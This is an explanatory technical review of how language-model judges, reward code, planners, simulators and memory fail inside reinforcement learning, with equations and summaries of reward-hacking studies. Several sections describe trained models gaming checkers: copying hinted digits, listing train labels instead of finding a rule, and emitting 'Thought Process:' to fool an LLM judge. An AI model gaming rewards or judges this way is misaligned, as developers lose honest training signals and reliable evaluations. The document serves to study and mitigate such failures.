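# How language-model components fail inside reinforcement learning

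## Where a language model enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the policy, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers have used this method on video games, board games and robots, and now also use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

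Engineers also use language models inside the training loop. A language model may grade the policy's output, write the code that computes the reward, propose plans, simulate the environment, or record what happened earlier. Any of these outputs can be wrong, and the training algorithm has no independent way to detect the errors, so it pushes the policy towards whatever earned reward.

### The training loop

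In DoorKey, a puzzle from a collection of simple grid worlds called MiniGrid, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of cells and has seven actions, including turning, moving forward, picking something up, and "toggle", which opens a door if the agent has the key. The environment gives a reward only at the goal. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. Without any help, the agents ended training with a success rate of 99.8% on a 5-by-5 grid and 2.3% on an 8-by-8 grid. On the larger grid, an agent that starts out moving at random almost never completes the whole sequence, so it almost never receives a reward and training has almost nothing to reinforce. Such rewards, which researchers call sparse, are one of the main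 reasons for adding a language model, whose training text includes many examples of keys opening doors.

Write $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of it is a trajectory, $\tau$. Training tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

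Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its face value. To increase $J$, policy-gradient methods repeatedly move the policy's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

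The first factor is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The second, $\hat{A}_t$, is the advantage, which measures how much better than expected the outcome was after that action. The update makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. What the designers wanted enters the formula only through the reward used to compute $\hat{A}_t$.

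Judging whether an answer did better than expected requires a baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each state. When the policy is a large language model, the critic is usually another model of similar size, which adds substantial memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

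If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, the two rewarded answers get an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six get about −0.6. If one of the rewarded answers is wrong, its tokens still receive the same +1.7 as those of the correct one. When all the answers succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the question then contributes nothing to the policy update (apart from a separate penalty term that holds the policy near a reference model). *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which tried GRPO in classical reinforcement-learning environments, notes that a single score for the whole episode cannot assign credit within it. A DoorKey agent that circled the room before finding the key and reaching the goal would have its circling reinforced along with everything else.

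### Robots with a helper, and language models as learners

By 2024, there was already a substantial literature on using language models to assist reinforcement learning. In *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) sorted these uses into four roles. An information processor turns instructions or raw observations into a form the agent can use. A reward designer scores behaviour directly or writes code that does so. A decision-maker proposes actions or narrows the choice, and a generator predicts trajectories or explains the policy's choices. Cao and colleagues present the roles mainly as remedies for problems in reinforcement learning. For instance, they note that errors in a learned model of the environment accumulate as it predicts further ahead, and suggest that language models could help reduce them.

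*Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2026) reviews 125 works. It classifies each language-model module by the part of the update it changes, and treats the module as a possible source of both help and bias. For language models that predict the environment, it names "hallucinated dynamics" as the dominant risk, meaning predicted trajectories that are coherent but physically invalid. The review was posted in March 2026, has not passed peer review and reports no new experiments. Its table of failure modes is therefore best read as a list of mechanisms to look for, and does not show how often each one occurs.

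The review covers agents, such as robots, game players and web agents, that act in an environment with help from a language model. It excludes work that uses reinforcement learning to improve the language model itself, on the grounds that the objective differs and other failure modes dominate. That limit is sensible for the review's purpose, but much of the measured evidence on judges comes from the excluded work.

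When reinforcement learning is used to train a language model, the model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, or the whole answer if it is treated as a single action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the people with an AI judge, whose blind spots carry over into the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checker, a program that compares final answers or runs tests. A checker applies its rule reliably, but if the rule covers only the final answer, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

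The update formula is the same for a language-model policy and a grid agent, so a wrong reward does the same kind of damage to either. But they have different opportunities to obtain one. A grid agent can influence a judge only through what it does in the grid, whereas a language-model policy writes the text that the judge reads, so training can lead it to wording, tone or layout that raises the score. It seems safest to expect judges to be harder to fool in robotics and games than the language-model results suggest, at least where the judge sees an accurate record of what happened.

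### Five places for a language model

A language model can affect the second formula in only a few ways. It can change the reward, and through it the advantage. It can also change which episodes the average includes, or what the policy observes when it acts.

| Component | What goes in | What comes out | What it changes in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The task and the policy's answer, or a log of its behaviour | A score, or accept/reject | The reward and so the advantage, or the weight of a whole episode |
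| Author of reward code | A description of the environment and of the data the code may read | A program that computes a reward at every step | The reward and so the advantage |
| Planner | The goal and the current situation | A subgoal or a list of actions | Which actions the policy tries, and so which episodes it learns from |
| Simulator | A state and a proposed action | A predicted next state, sometimes with a reward | The training data: predicted episodes join or replace real ones |
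| Memory | Past observations, tool outputs, earlier notes | A summary or a retrieved note | The state on which the policy acts |

**Judge.** Suppose a judge reads text logs of DoorKey episodes and rewards the agent for opening the door. An agent without the key toggles the door, which stays shut. The log line "agent toggles door" looks much like success. If the judge accepts it, the useless toggle gets a positive advantage and becomes more common. Some systems instead multiply each episode's contribution to training by the judge's score. Shahnazari and colleagues argue that when the judge is slightly miscalibrated, these soft weights tend to work better than a hard gate, which either uses an episode at full weight or discards it.

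In Wang, Tang and colleagues' system, the language model writes reward code. It receives a description of the environment and returns a Python function, which the training program calls at every step with the observation, the action, the environment's own reward and some extra fields, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. The function can then add reward shaping, which means intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the rare final one. Suppose it gives 0.01 for every step on which the agent holds the key, and reaching the goal gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that picks up the key and stands still for 300 steps collects 3, while one that walks straight to the goal collects little more than 1. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. In their audit of reward functions that the language model wrote in a single attempt, the two dominant patterns were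 reward flooding and misreading the task or the programming interface. Because reward code is finished before the policy trains on it, a mistake in it repeats identically each time, whereas a language model acting as a judge makes a new decision about every output. However, a person can read the code and find the mistake.

**Planner.** A planner might name an object that doesn't exist, such as a red key when the only key is yellow. It might also put steps in an impossible order, such as sending the agent to the goal before the door is open. The policy can learn to ignore bad proposals if they are only suggestions. But if it must follow them, it can spend whole episodes on a subgoal it cannot reach, and those episodes give training no successful sequence to reinforce. The planner does not affect the reward unless the designers also reward the agent for completing subgoals.

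A language model used as a **simulator** predicts what happens after each of the agent's actions. If the agent toggles a locked door without a key, the model may wrongly predict that the door opens, since doors in ordinary text usually do. Every later step in the predicted episode builds on that mistake, so the agent walks through to the goal and earns a predicted reward. A policy that trains on enough of these episodes learns to skip the key, and then can't get through the locked door in the real grid.

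**Memory.** A note written by a language model can become outdated. For example, the note "the door is open" may be correct when written, but the environment locks the door again before the system retrieves the note in the next episode. The policy then heads for the doorway without looking for the key and fails. The reward is accurate, but the update can still wrongly discourage walking to the doorway, which would have been the right response had the note been true. The note stays in place until something overwrites it. Cao and colleagues' information processor can fail in a similar way, for example by translating an instruction into the wrong target.

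Many systems combine several of these components, and an error in one can then become the input of another.

### Names for the failures

A judge or checker makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong output, as with the toggle in the DoorKey log, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The two errors affect training differently. A false negative wastes a success, because the rejected correct answer is scored like a wrong one (−0.6 in the group of eight answers above). A false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) assumes there are no false negatives, to isolate the effect of false positives. This simplifies the analysis, but a real judge will usually make both kinds of error.

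The wider term "hallucination" refers to output that presents something as real when it does not exist or did not happen. The planner hallucinates the red key, and the simulator hallucinates the door opening without a key. A language model in training can also hallucinate, by citing an invented fact or describing a calculation it never did. The term applies to a single output, whether or not training reinforces it. A hallucination that earns no reward may disappear as training continues.

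Reward hacking, by contrast, describes what happens over the course of training: reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1, under a proxy that counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. In DoorKey, the agent that stands still with the key and the agent that reaches the goal follow two such policies.

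This definition sets a very strict standard for proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable, and knowing this is little help in predicting whether training will actually find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a narrower test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This test allows a proxy to rank some policies wrongly, provided that training leaves the policy no worse than it started.

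Several of the DoorKey errors fall outside both definitions. A planner that sends the agent after a red key wastes episodes but does not raise any reward. The simulator's mistake does fit, because predicted reward rises while success in the real grid does not. A judge that simply accepts or rejects answers fits most closely. Moya and colleagues define the proxy as the probability that the judge accepts the policy's answer, and the true return as the probability that the answer is correct. Hacking then means that the first probability rises while the second falls.

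## Why rewarded errors can grow during training

A judge or checker that only accepts or rejects divides a policy's outputs into three groups: correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues write $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ for the three probabilities. If the checker accepts every correct answer, as they assume, then

$$p=p_G+p_H,\qquad q=\frac{p_H}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of acceptance and $q$ is the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward equals $p$. A policy with $p=0.6$ therefore earns the same reward whether all of its accepted answers are correct or none of them are. Training raises $p$, but researchers disagree about its effect on $q$, with theorems and experiments on both sides.

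### The hacked share before training

Bayes' rule gives the hacked share at the start. If the policy answers correctly with probability $a$, and the checker accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and all correct ones, then

$$q_0=\frac{f(1-a)}{a+f(1-a)}$$

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the model is 20% accurate, 1,000 answers include 200 correct and 800 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 40 of the wrong ones. So 40 of the 240 rewarded answers, or 17%, are wrong.

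| Policy's accuracy | Wrong answers among the rewarded ones |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The same checker is a much worse source of reward on hard tasks than on easy ones. If it also rejects 30% of correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 17% to 22%. On a hard question, a GRPO group of eight answers may contain only one accepted answer. If that answer is wrong, it gets an advantage of about +2.6, while the other seven get −0.4.

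The 5% is the judge's average acceptance rate over the wrong answers the policy currently writes. A real judge may accept one kind of wrong answer nearly always and another never, so the kinds of wrong answer the policy writes matter as much as the judge's average (the next section combines the two as exposure). The average also changes as the policy changes, which explains several of the disagreements below.

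### A condition for growth

The probability of a correct answer is $p(1-q)$, so it can rise even while the hacked share grows. If $p$ goes from 0.4 to 0.8 and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.2, correct answers go from 36% to 64% of outputs, and accepted errors from 4% to 16%. Reward hacking in the strict sense requires correctness to fall. With a dot for the rate of change during training, Moya and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

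$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the checker accepts more answers overall.

To find out when $q$ itself grows, they study an idealised form of training in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest. For each group of outputs, let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ or $\bar s_N$ be the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the logarithm of that group's probability. Their condition for a rising $q$, which is both necessary and sufficient, is

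$$q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2+(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)>0$$

Moya and colleagues call the term with $q$ "hack bias". It is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if correct answers are tidier than rejected ones and accepted errors are tidier still, an update towards tidiness favours the accepted errors most, even if the update comes entirely from correct answers. But if correct answers differ from rejected ones in their careful calculation, and the accepted errors lack it, the leakage is negative and can outweigh the bias.

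The condition is easy to evaluate for a policy with one prompt, three possible answers (one per group) and a separate parameter for each answer's probability. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if errors already make up more than half of the accepted answers, and shrinks if they make up less. Policies that use the same parameters in many situations may not have this threshold. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of simple one-step tasks, the hacked share grew in a run where it started at 30%, and correctness first rose and then fell. When it started at 50%, correctness fell throughout, and when it started at 10%, both reward and correctness improved.

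Moya and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits of a sequence according to given rules. An answer is correct only if every digit is right, but the checker compares only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it, so copying the hint earns full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepts and 40% answers that it rejects, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the checker accepted 99.4% of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

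This clearly demonstrates that rewarded errors can grow during sampled training of a language model, as the equations allow. It is poor evidence of how often this happens, because half of the accepted examples were errors by design and the prompt spelled out the cheat. The condition for growth is also local, since the score directions change as the policy changes, so a share that grows now may shrink later. Moya and colleagues also prove limits on detecting accepted errors from the training record and propose a correction based on audits, both covered later with the remedies.

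### The case for inheritance

There is an equally simple argument that $q$ should not move at all. Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training then aims to maximise

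$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The probability of every answer with the same reward is multiplied by the same factor. A correct answer and an accepted error both have a reward of 1, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter that makes accepted answers more probable without changing their proportions. The formula is a standard result that predates the paper.

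Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting policy gives the correct one 20%, an accepted error 5% and a rejected answer 75%. At $\beta=0.5$ the factor for the accepted answers is $e^2\approx 7.4$, and at $\beta=0.2$ it is $e^5\approx 148$. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 100% gives:

| | Start | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta\to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 57% | 78% | 80% |
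| Accepted error | 5% | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| Rejected answer | 75% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Hacked share $q$ | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate on the policy's own wrong answers | 6% | 33% | 91% | 100% |

The accepted error and the correct answer both become four times as common. This is not reward hacking, because correctness rises along with reward. On this account, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same as in the starting model, and keeping it low requires a better starting model or a better checker.

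The result holds for each prompt separately, but the hacked share pooled across all rewarded answers can still rise. Suppose the starting model has a high hacked share on hard prompts and a low one on easy prompts. Training raises acceptance mostly on the hard prompts, because the easy ones have less room to improve. Hard prompts then supply a larger fraction of the rewarded answers, so the pooled share rises even though the share for each prompt stays the same. In Li and colleagues' test environment, this effect alone would add 5.7 percentage points to the pooled share.

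For the digit task, though, the filter wrongly predicts that the hacked share would stay near one half, where the fine-tuning mixture set it. GRPO raised it to about 98%.

### Errors that many prompts share

The filter result describes the end point of an optimisation in which the answer probabilities for each prompt can change freely. In practice, an algorithm takes many small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and all the prompts share one set of parameters, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

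To isolate this effect, Li and colleagues used a task small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. A two-layer transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with 101,706 parameters multiplies single digits. There are 64 prompts, from 2×2 to 9×9, and 100 possible answers, from "00" to "99". For each prompt, the checker accepts the right answer and one specific wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied the number of prompts for which the checker accepts the same wrong answer, which they call that answer's universality.

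Suppose the checker accepts "17" as the answer to 7×8 but not to any of the other 63 prompts. For 7×8, "17" earns an above-average reward, so the update makes it more likely. On the other prompts it earns nothing, so the update makes it less likely whenever the model produces it. Because the same parameters produce "17" on every prompt, these updates also make it less likely for 7×8. If the checker accepts "17" on all 64 prompts, every update makes it more likely.

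If the checker accepts an average fraction $V$ of all answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of $1-V$ on a prompt that accepts it and $-V$ on one that does not (before dividing by the standard deviation). If a fraction $u$ of prompts accept it, and the model is equally likely to produce it on all of them, the average push is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

A shared wrong answer becomes more common while $u$, the fraction of prompts where it is rewarded, exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, an error can grow early on and then shrink. In general, $u$ must weight each prompt by how often the model produces the error there and how strongly an update on that prompt carries over to others. Li and colleagues stress that this describes only one channel of influence between prompts, and that other channels in their model are about as large. The formula therefore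 suggests a direction of change but doesn't predict where training ends.

Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share averaged 0.128 across prompts, and 44% of answers were correct. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, the share fell to 0.025 after training and true accuracy rose to 97%. When all the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose to 0.160 and true accuracy to 84%. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the hacked share no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer, which is good evidence that the shared parameters cause this dependence.

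At moderate learning rates, training reliably suppressed errors that were accepted on few prompts. The increase for a fully shared error, from an average hacked share of 0.128 to 0.160, is less reliable. Across ten random seeds, the final share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, so one bad run accounts for much of the higher average. These figures come from the learning rate that someone would choose by looking only at the checker's reward. At three times that rate, the share rose in all ten seeds, by 0.60 on average. Training with GRPO also raised it, by 0.66. At the two highest learning rates, even the error accepted on one prompt grew, and accuracy collapsed.

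Li and colleagues then compared two repairs of the checker. The starting model for this test had learned two wrong answers to each prompt that the checker accepted, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One repair made the checker reject the shared error, and the other made it reject all the prompt-specific errors. Each repair removed 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer, so someone inspecting only the checker would rate them equally. At the higher learning rate, fixing the shared error left the policy 38 percentage points more accurate than fixing the prompt-specific ones (95% interval: 22 to 55 points). At the selected learning rate, the gap was 8 points. With separate parameters for each prompt, there was still a gap of 6 points, so sharing parameters across prompts explains most of the 38-point gap but perhaps none of the 8-point gap.

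A KL penalty pulls training back towards the filter, which can help or hurt. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, a strong penalty ($\beta=0.3$) cancelled the beneficial suppression, and accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

These results come from a toy setting, in which Li and colleagues used supervised training to plant errors that were identical two-digit strings. A language model's shared error would more likely be a way of answering, such as always stating its conclusion confidently. No one has yet measured universality, as Li and colleagues define it, for a large model and a real checker.

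### Is a noisy reward good enough?

Several studies conclude that reinforcement learning copes well with unreliable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this from a simple model of GRPO. Let $b$ be the probability of a wrong answer and $Y$ the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, a quantity statisticians call Youden's index. Then

$$\dot b=-\eta\,\frac{Y}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

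where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $Y$ is positive, so the sign of $Y$ decides the direction. If correct answers earn rewards more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows the process down. If $Y$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs under artificial noise, and accuracy on held-out problems improved or deteriorated according to the sign of $Y$.

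Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the rewards of a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers with a fixed probability. With up to 20% noise, scores late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training, and at 30% the loss was about 2 points. At 40% and above, the loss was substantial. These averages are uncertain, and at 20% noise the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

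Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so with noise probability $\varepsilon$ the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the clean one. Training can tolerate 20% noise of this kind because the update still points the right way on average, at 60% of its strength. Noise applied separately to each answer in a group does more harm because it scrambles their ranking. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.86 with this noise, 0.89 with whole-group noise and 0.90 with clean training, though from only two seeds.

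Both studies draw new noise each time they score a program. A wrong program that earns a reward by luck once will probably earn nothing the next time, so over many updates it does worse than a correct program. Real checkers, however, tend to repeat their errors. A test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, so a program with that bug earns the same reward as a correct one.

A false-positive rate of 5% can describe random errors or errors that always fall on the same answers. If the checker accepts every wrong answer one time in twenty, each wrong answer earns 0.05 on average, against 1 for a correct answer. If it always accepts one wrong answer in twenty and always rejects the rest, the accepted ones earn 1, so training does not favor correct answers over them. Youden's index starts at 0.95 in both cases, but in the second it falls during training. In the last row of the three-answer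 table, the false-positive rate on the remaining errors climbs from 6% to 91% as the rejected answer disappears, and the index falls from 0.94 to 0.09. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training. Their equation then gives the direction of training at each moment, but an index measured beforehand no longer guarantees the outcome.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of repeated errors by specifying by hand which wrong answers the checker would accept or which correct ones it would reject. Even on a simple task, different patterns of error delayed learning, made it level off early or caused it to collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted which would happen. This is probably the strongest reason not to rely on a judge's average accuracy. However, because the patterns were chosen by hand, the results don't show which outcome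 to expect from errors that occur naturally.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used natural errors and found surprisingly little damage. Zhang registered the main analysis before any training results existed, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. One set of runs was rewarded using the original tests (about three per task), and the other using a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Each set had five seeds, trained for 400 steps. On held-out tasks, the models trained on the stricter suite did better by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

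The original tests did reward wrong programs. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter suite found that nearly half were wrong; the others failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests or time limits. In about 12% of the GRPO groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the stricter suite, so these programs received all of the positive advantage. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter suite barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Most of the recurring wrong outputs already appeared when Zhang sampled from the untrained models.

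That looks like inheritance, even though Zhang used no KL penalty. Two smaller model families gave similar results on where the errors occur and how common they are. The evidence is limited because 400 steps is short and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to find better exploits. In an exploratory analysis of the main model, the held-out tasks with leaky tests improved 1.6 points less under the original tests, but this did not replicate cleanly in the other families.

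In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report much more damage. Their tasks describe some trains and label each one eastbound or westbound, and the model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker only tests whether the model's output gives the right label for each listed train, so a model can skip the rule and write that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on. To catch this, they rename the trains and cars and run the same output again, which makes a list of names fail while a real rule still works.

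Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, were trained, one with the original checker and the other with the renaming test. Under the original checker, the reward and the renaming-test score rose together for the first 250 steps. After that, the reward kept rising while the renaming-test score levelled off, and by about step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. When the renaming test supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker was used in only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the contrast between the runs is strong evidence that the original checker's weakness caused it.

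The experiment is weaker evidence that training amplified the shortcut within each problem. In the three-answer example, accepted errors also rise from 5% to 20% of outputs with no change in the hacked share. If listing was rare at the start but finding the rule was rarer still, selection alone could produce much of the gap. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how often the starting model did each on each problem, which the experiment does not report.

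Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 mini listed labels in 59 cases at its highest reasoning setting and in none at its lowest. The models not trained with this kind of reinforcement learning, including GPT-4o, never listed labels. Two of the three Olmo models trained with it never did either, so training on checked answers does not always produce the shortcut. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, had a longer run of reinforcement learning than its predecessor and listed labels in 13 of 1,000 tasks.

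Li and colleagues suggest that universality could reconcile findings like these. The gaps in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, so a program that exploits one gap doesn't work on other tasks, whereas listing labels works on all of Helff and colleagues' tasks. This explanation is plausible and fits the direction of the results, but not the details, because errors specific to one prompt shrank in the toy model at moderate learning rates but held steady in Zhang's runs. The studies also differ in model size, length of training and how easily a policy can find the shortcut by chance, and any of these could matter as much as universality.

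### From checkers to learned judges

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs with known gaps or from noise that researchers added. A language-model judge's errors instead depend on wording and style, which a policy can carry from one prompt to the next. If errors that can be exploited across many prompts are more likely to grow during training, that is a reason to expect judges to be riskier than test suites.

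The classic study of learned judges is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human preferences and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the imitations while tracking the original's score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, that score followed

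$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are constants fitted to the data (unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ above). The score rises at first, peaks where $\log d=\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1$, and then falls, even as the imitation's own score continues to improve. The curve describes an average and does not identify which errors are growing.

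In a small modern counterpart, Plesner and colleagues did two further runs in which a language model read the policy's program and predicted whether it would pass each test. These predictions replaced the actual test results as the reward. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a true score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. The final score was still higher than the untrained model's 0.487.

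Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but programs accepted by the weaker judge were less likely to be correct, partly because the policy trained with it wrote weaker programs. There was only one run per judge, and the judge's reward was measured on training problems while the true score was measured on held-out ones. The pattern is consistent with overoptimisation, but these runs don't show which mistakes the policy learned to exploit.

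## Judges that accept wrong answers

The simplest job for a learned judge is to compare two answers. The training program sends the judge the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, with an instruction to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. The judge replies YES or NO, and the program turns the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, or weigh several qualities of a long text as a rubric judge does. Most language models do this well on ordinary answers, but several widely used ones also accept a lone colon as a correct answer to a maths problem.

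### Why engineers use a judge at all

Suppose a question asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is π/4 and the policy writes 45°. The answer is correct, but a checker that compares mathematical expressions may reject it because it has no rule for converting degrees to radians. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often checkers reject correct answers. They ran three popular checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to problems from four maths datasets. As the standard, they used GPT-4o's verdicts, after confirming that these closely matched human ones.

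Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it equals one minus the hacked share. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Precision was about 99% or higher everywhere, but recall ranged from 78% to 95%, except on a dataset of general science questions, where it was only 35% to 58%. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers can take many forms.

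Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, giving the judge only the answers that the checker rejected. With a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the judge, recall on the DeepScaleR maths dataset rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. The judge handles the hardest cases, and about 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The combination still improved training. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six maths benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0 with the checker alone and to 57.3 with the combination.

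For agents that act in an environment, rules can help by limiting what the judge decides. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or rescheduling a meeting when a friend replies. Its verifier compares the agent's write actions (those that change something) with a list that human annotators prepared. A program checks identifiers, order and timing, and a language model compares only flexible content such as the wording of a message. On 450 hand-labelled runs, this verifier had a precision of 99% and a recall of 95%. A language model judging alone had a recall of 83% and a precision of 53%, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures.

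Froger and colleagues also report cases of "judge-hacking", and their verifier includes checks against it where the language model compares text. Judge-hacking would probably occur there because an agent can word a message freely but has to match an identifier exactly.

### Rewards for empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a training run that collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. During training on 30,000 questions, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were only the words "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were variations on "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

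The run used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO, with a small KL penalty that evidently didn't prevent the collapse. In the growth theory's terms, nearly all prompts share this error, so updates on different prompts reinforce it together.

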